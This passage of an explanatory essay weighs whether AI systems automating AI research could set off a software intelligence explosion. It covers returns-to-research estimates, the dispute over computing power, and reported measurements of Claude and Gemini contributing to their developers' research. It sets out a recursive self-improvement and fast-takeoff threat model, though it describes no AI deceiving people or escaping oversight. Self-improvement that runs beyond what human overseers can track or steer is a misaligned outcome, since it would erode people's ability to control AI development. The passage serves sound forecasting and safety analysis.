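Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson then allow for improvements that these figures don't include, such as better ways of using a model after training. They guess that R is between 1 and 4 for AI research as a whole, or between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed. They put the chance of an accelerating software explosion at 30–60 per cent, assuming no new chips arrive and people don't intervene.

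Progress could be fast for a while even if R is below 1. If R is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If R is 3, each doubling takes only 63 per cent as long as the one before, so AI would improve enormously within three months unless R fell. R must fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

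Long training runs are an obstacle to recursive self-improvement. Eth and Davidson, anticipating Ord's result, answer that each run could be shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they fit into eight. To achieve this, developers must use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of improving the next model. A thirtyfold gain could, for instance, cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Ord accepts the arithmetic but expects training times to reach a minimum.

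### The dispute over computing power

The more serious objection is that past progress in software may have depended on growing numbers of chips for experiments.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI examine this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using figures for OpenAI. From late 2022, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, the company's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If software efficiency grew threefold a year, R was just under 1.

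That figure describes a company whose computing power and staff both grew. In a software explosion only the labour grows, so Ho and Whitfill multiply R by labour's one-third share, which leaves about 0.3. Replacing their threefold growth in efficiency with the sixfold estimate raises the result only to about 0.5. Also using Greenblatt's larger weight of 0.55 for labour still gives a little under 0.9. On these figures, AI research would speed up when AI systems took it over, but progress would then gradually slow unless developers kept adding chips.

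Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could catch design mistakes before an experiment begins, or stop experiments as soon as the answer is clear. But if small models are no longer informative about the best ones, experiments will need more computing power as AI improves.

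Both sides rely on poor data. Counting published papers misses ideas from other fields, and counting one company's staff misses ideas from outside the company. Jones's formula also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. This would test the disputed assumption directly, but only a company with a very large number of chips could run the test at the scale of the best models.

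A shortage of chips also wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff if AI helped produce more of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, in which computing power is the only limit on the pace.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to track how much of the self-improvement loop AI already performs. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude at least worked alongside people on more than 90 per cent of the research, but did none of it entirely by itself.

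To produce the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic's models were therefore assessing their own contribution, and a shared bias could affect both steps.

Research also doesn't speed up in direct proportion to the share of the work AI does. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the total time by 90 per cent, including the time people spend checking results and waiting for experiments. Claude does speed up some of the remaining work, so the true effect could be larger.

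Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Two months later, METR estimated that the pace of model improvement had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, though Tadepalli disputes AI's share.

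Claude's research judgement also seems to be improving. The Next Web describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. However, people may be most likely to choose badly at difficult points, so Claude wouldn't necessarily do as well running a whole project.

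In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI had completed 91.3 per cent of its code changes by September, but 虎嗅网 reports that only 11.9 per cent went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Evidently, either writing code had not been limiting progress, or people spent much of the time they saved directing and correcting the AI.

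The next month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the company's Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs by itself. His statement is hard to reconcile fully with the October report, which credited the first Gemini 4 model's strong results to more computing power and investment. AI's contribution may have grown over those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that doesn't show up as faster progress in ability.

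Outsiders can't tell from release dates how long it takes for an improved model to help produce a better successor. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, about one every 12 days, but they were versions of one generation with different balances of speed and depth. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would show whether the rounds are getting shorter.
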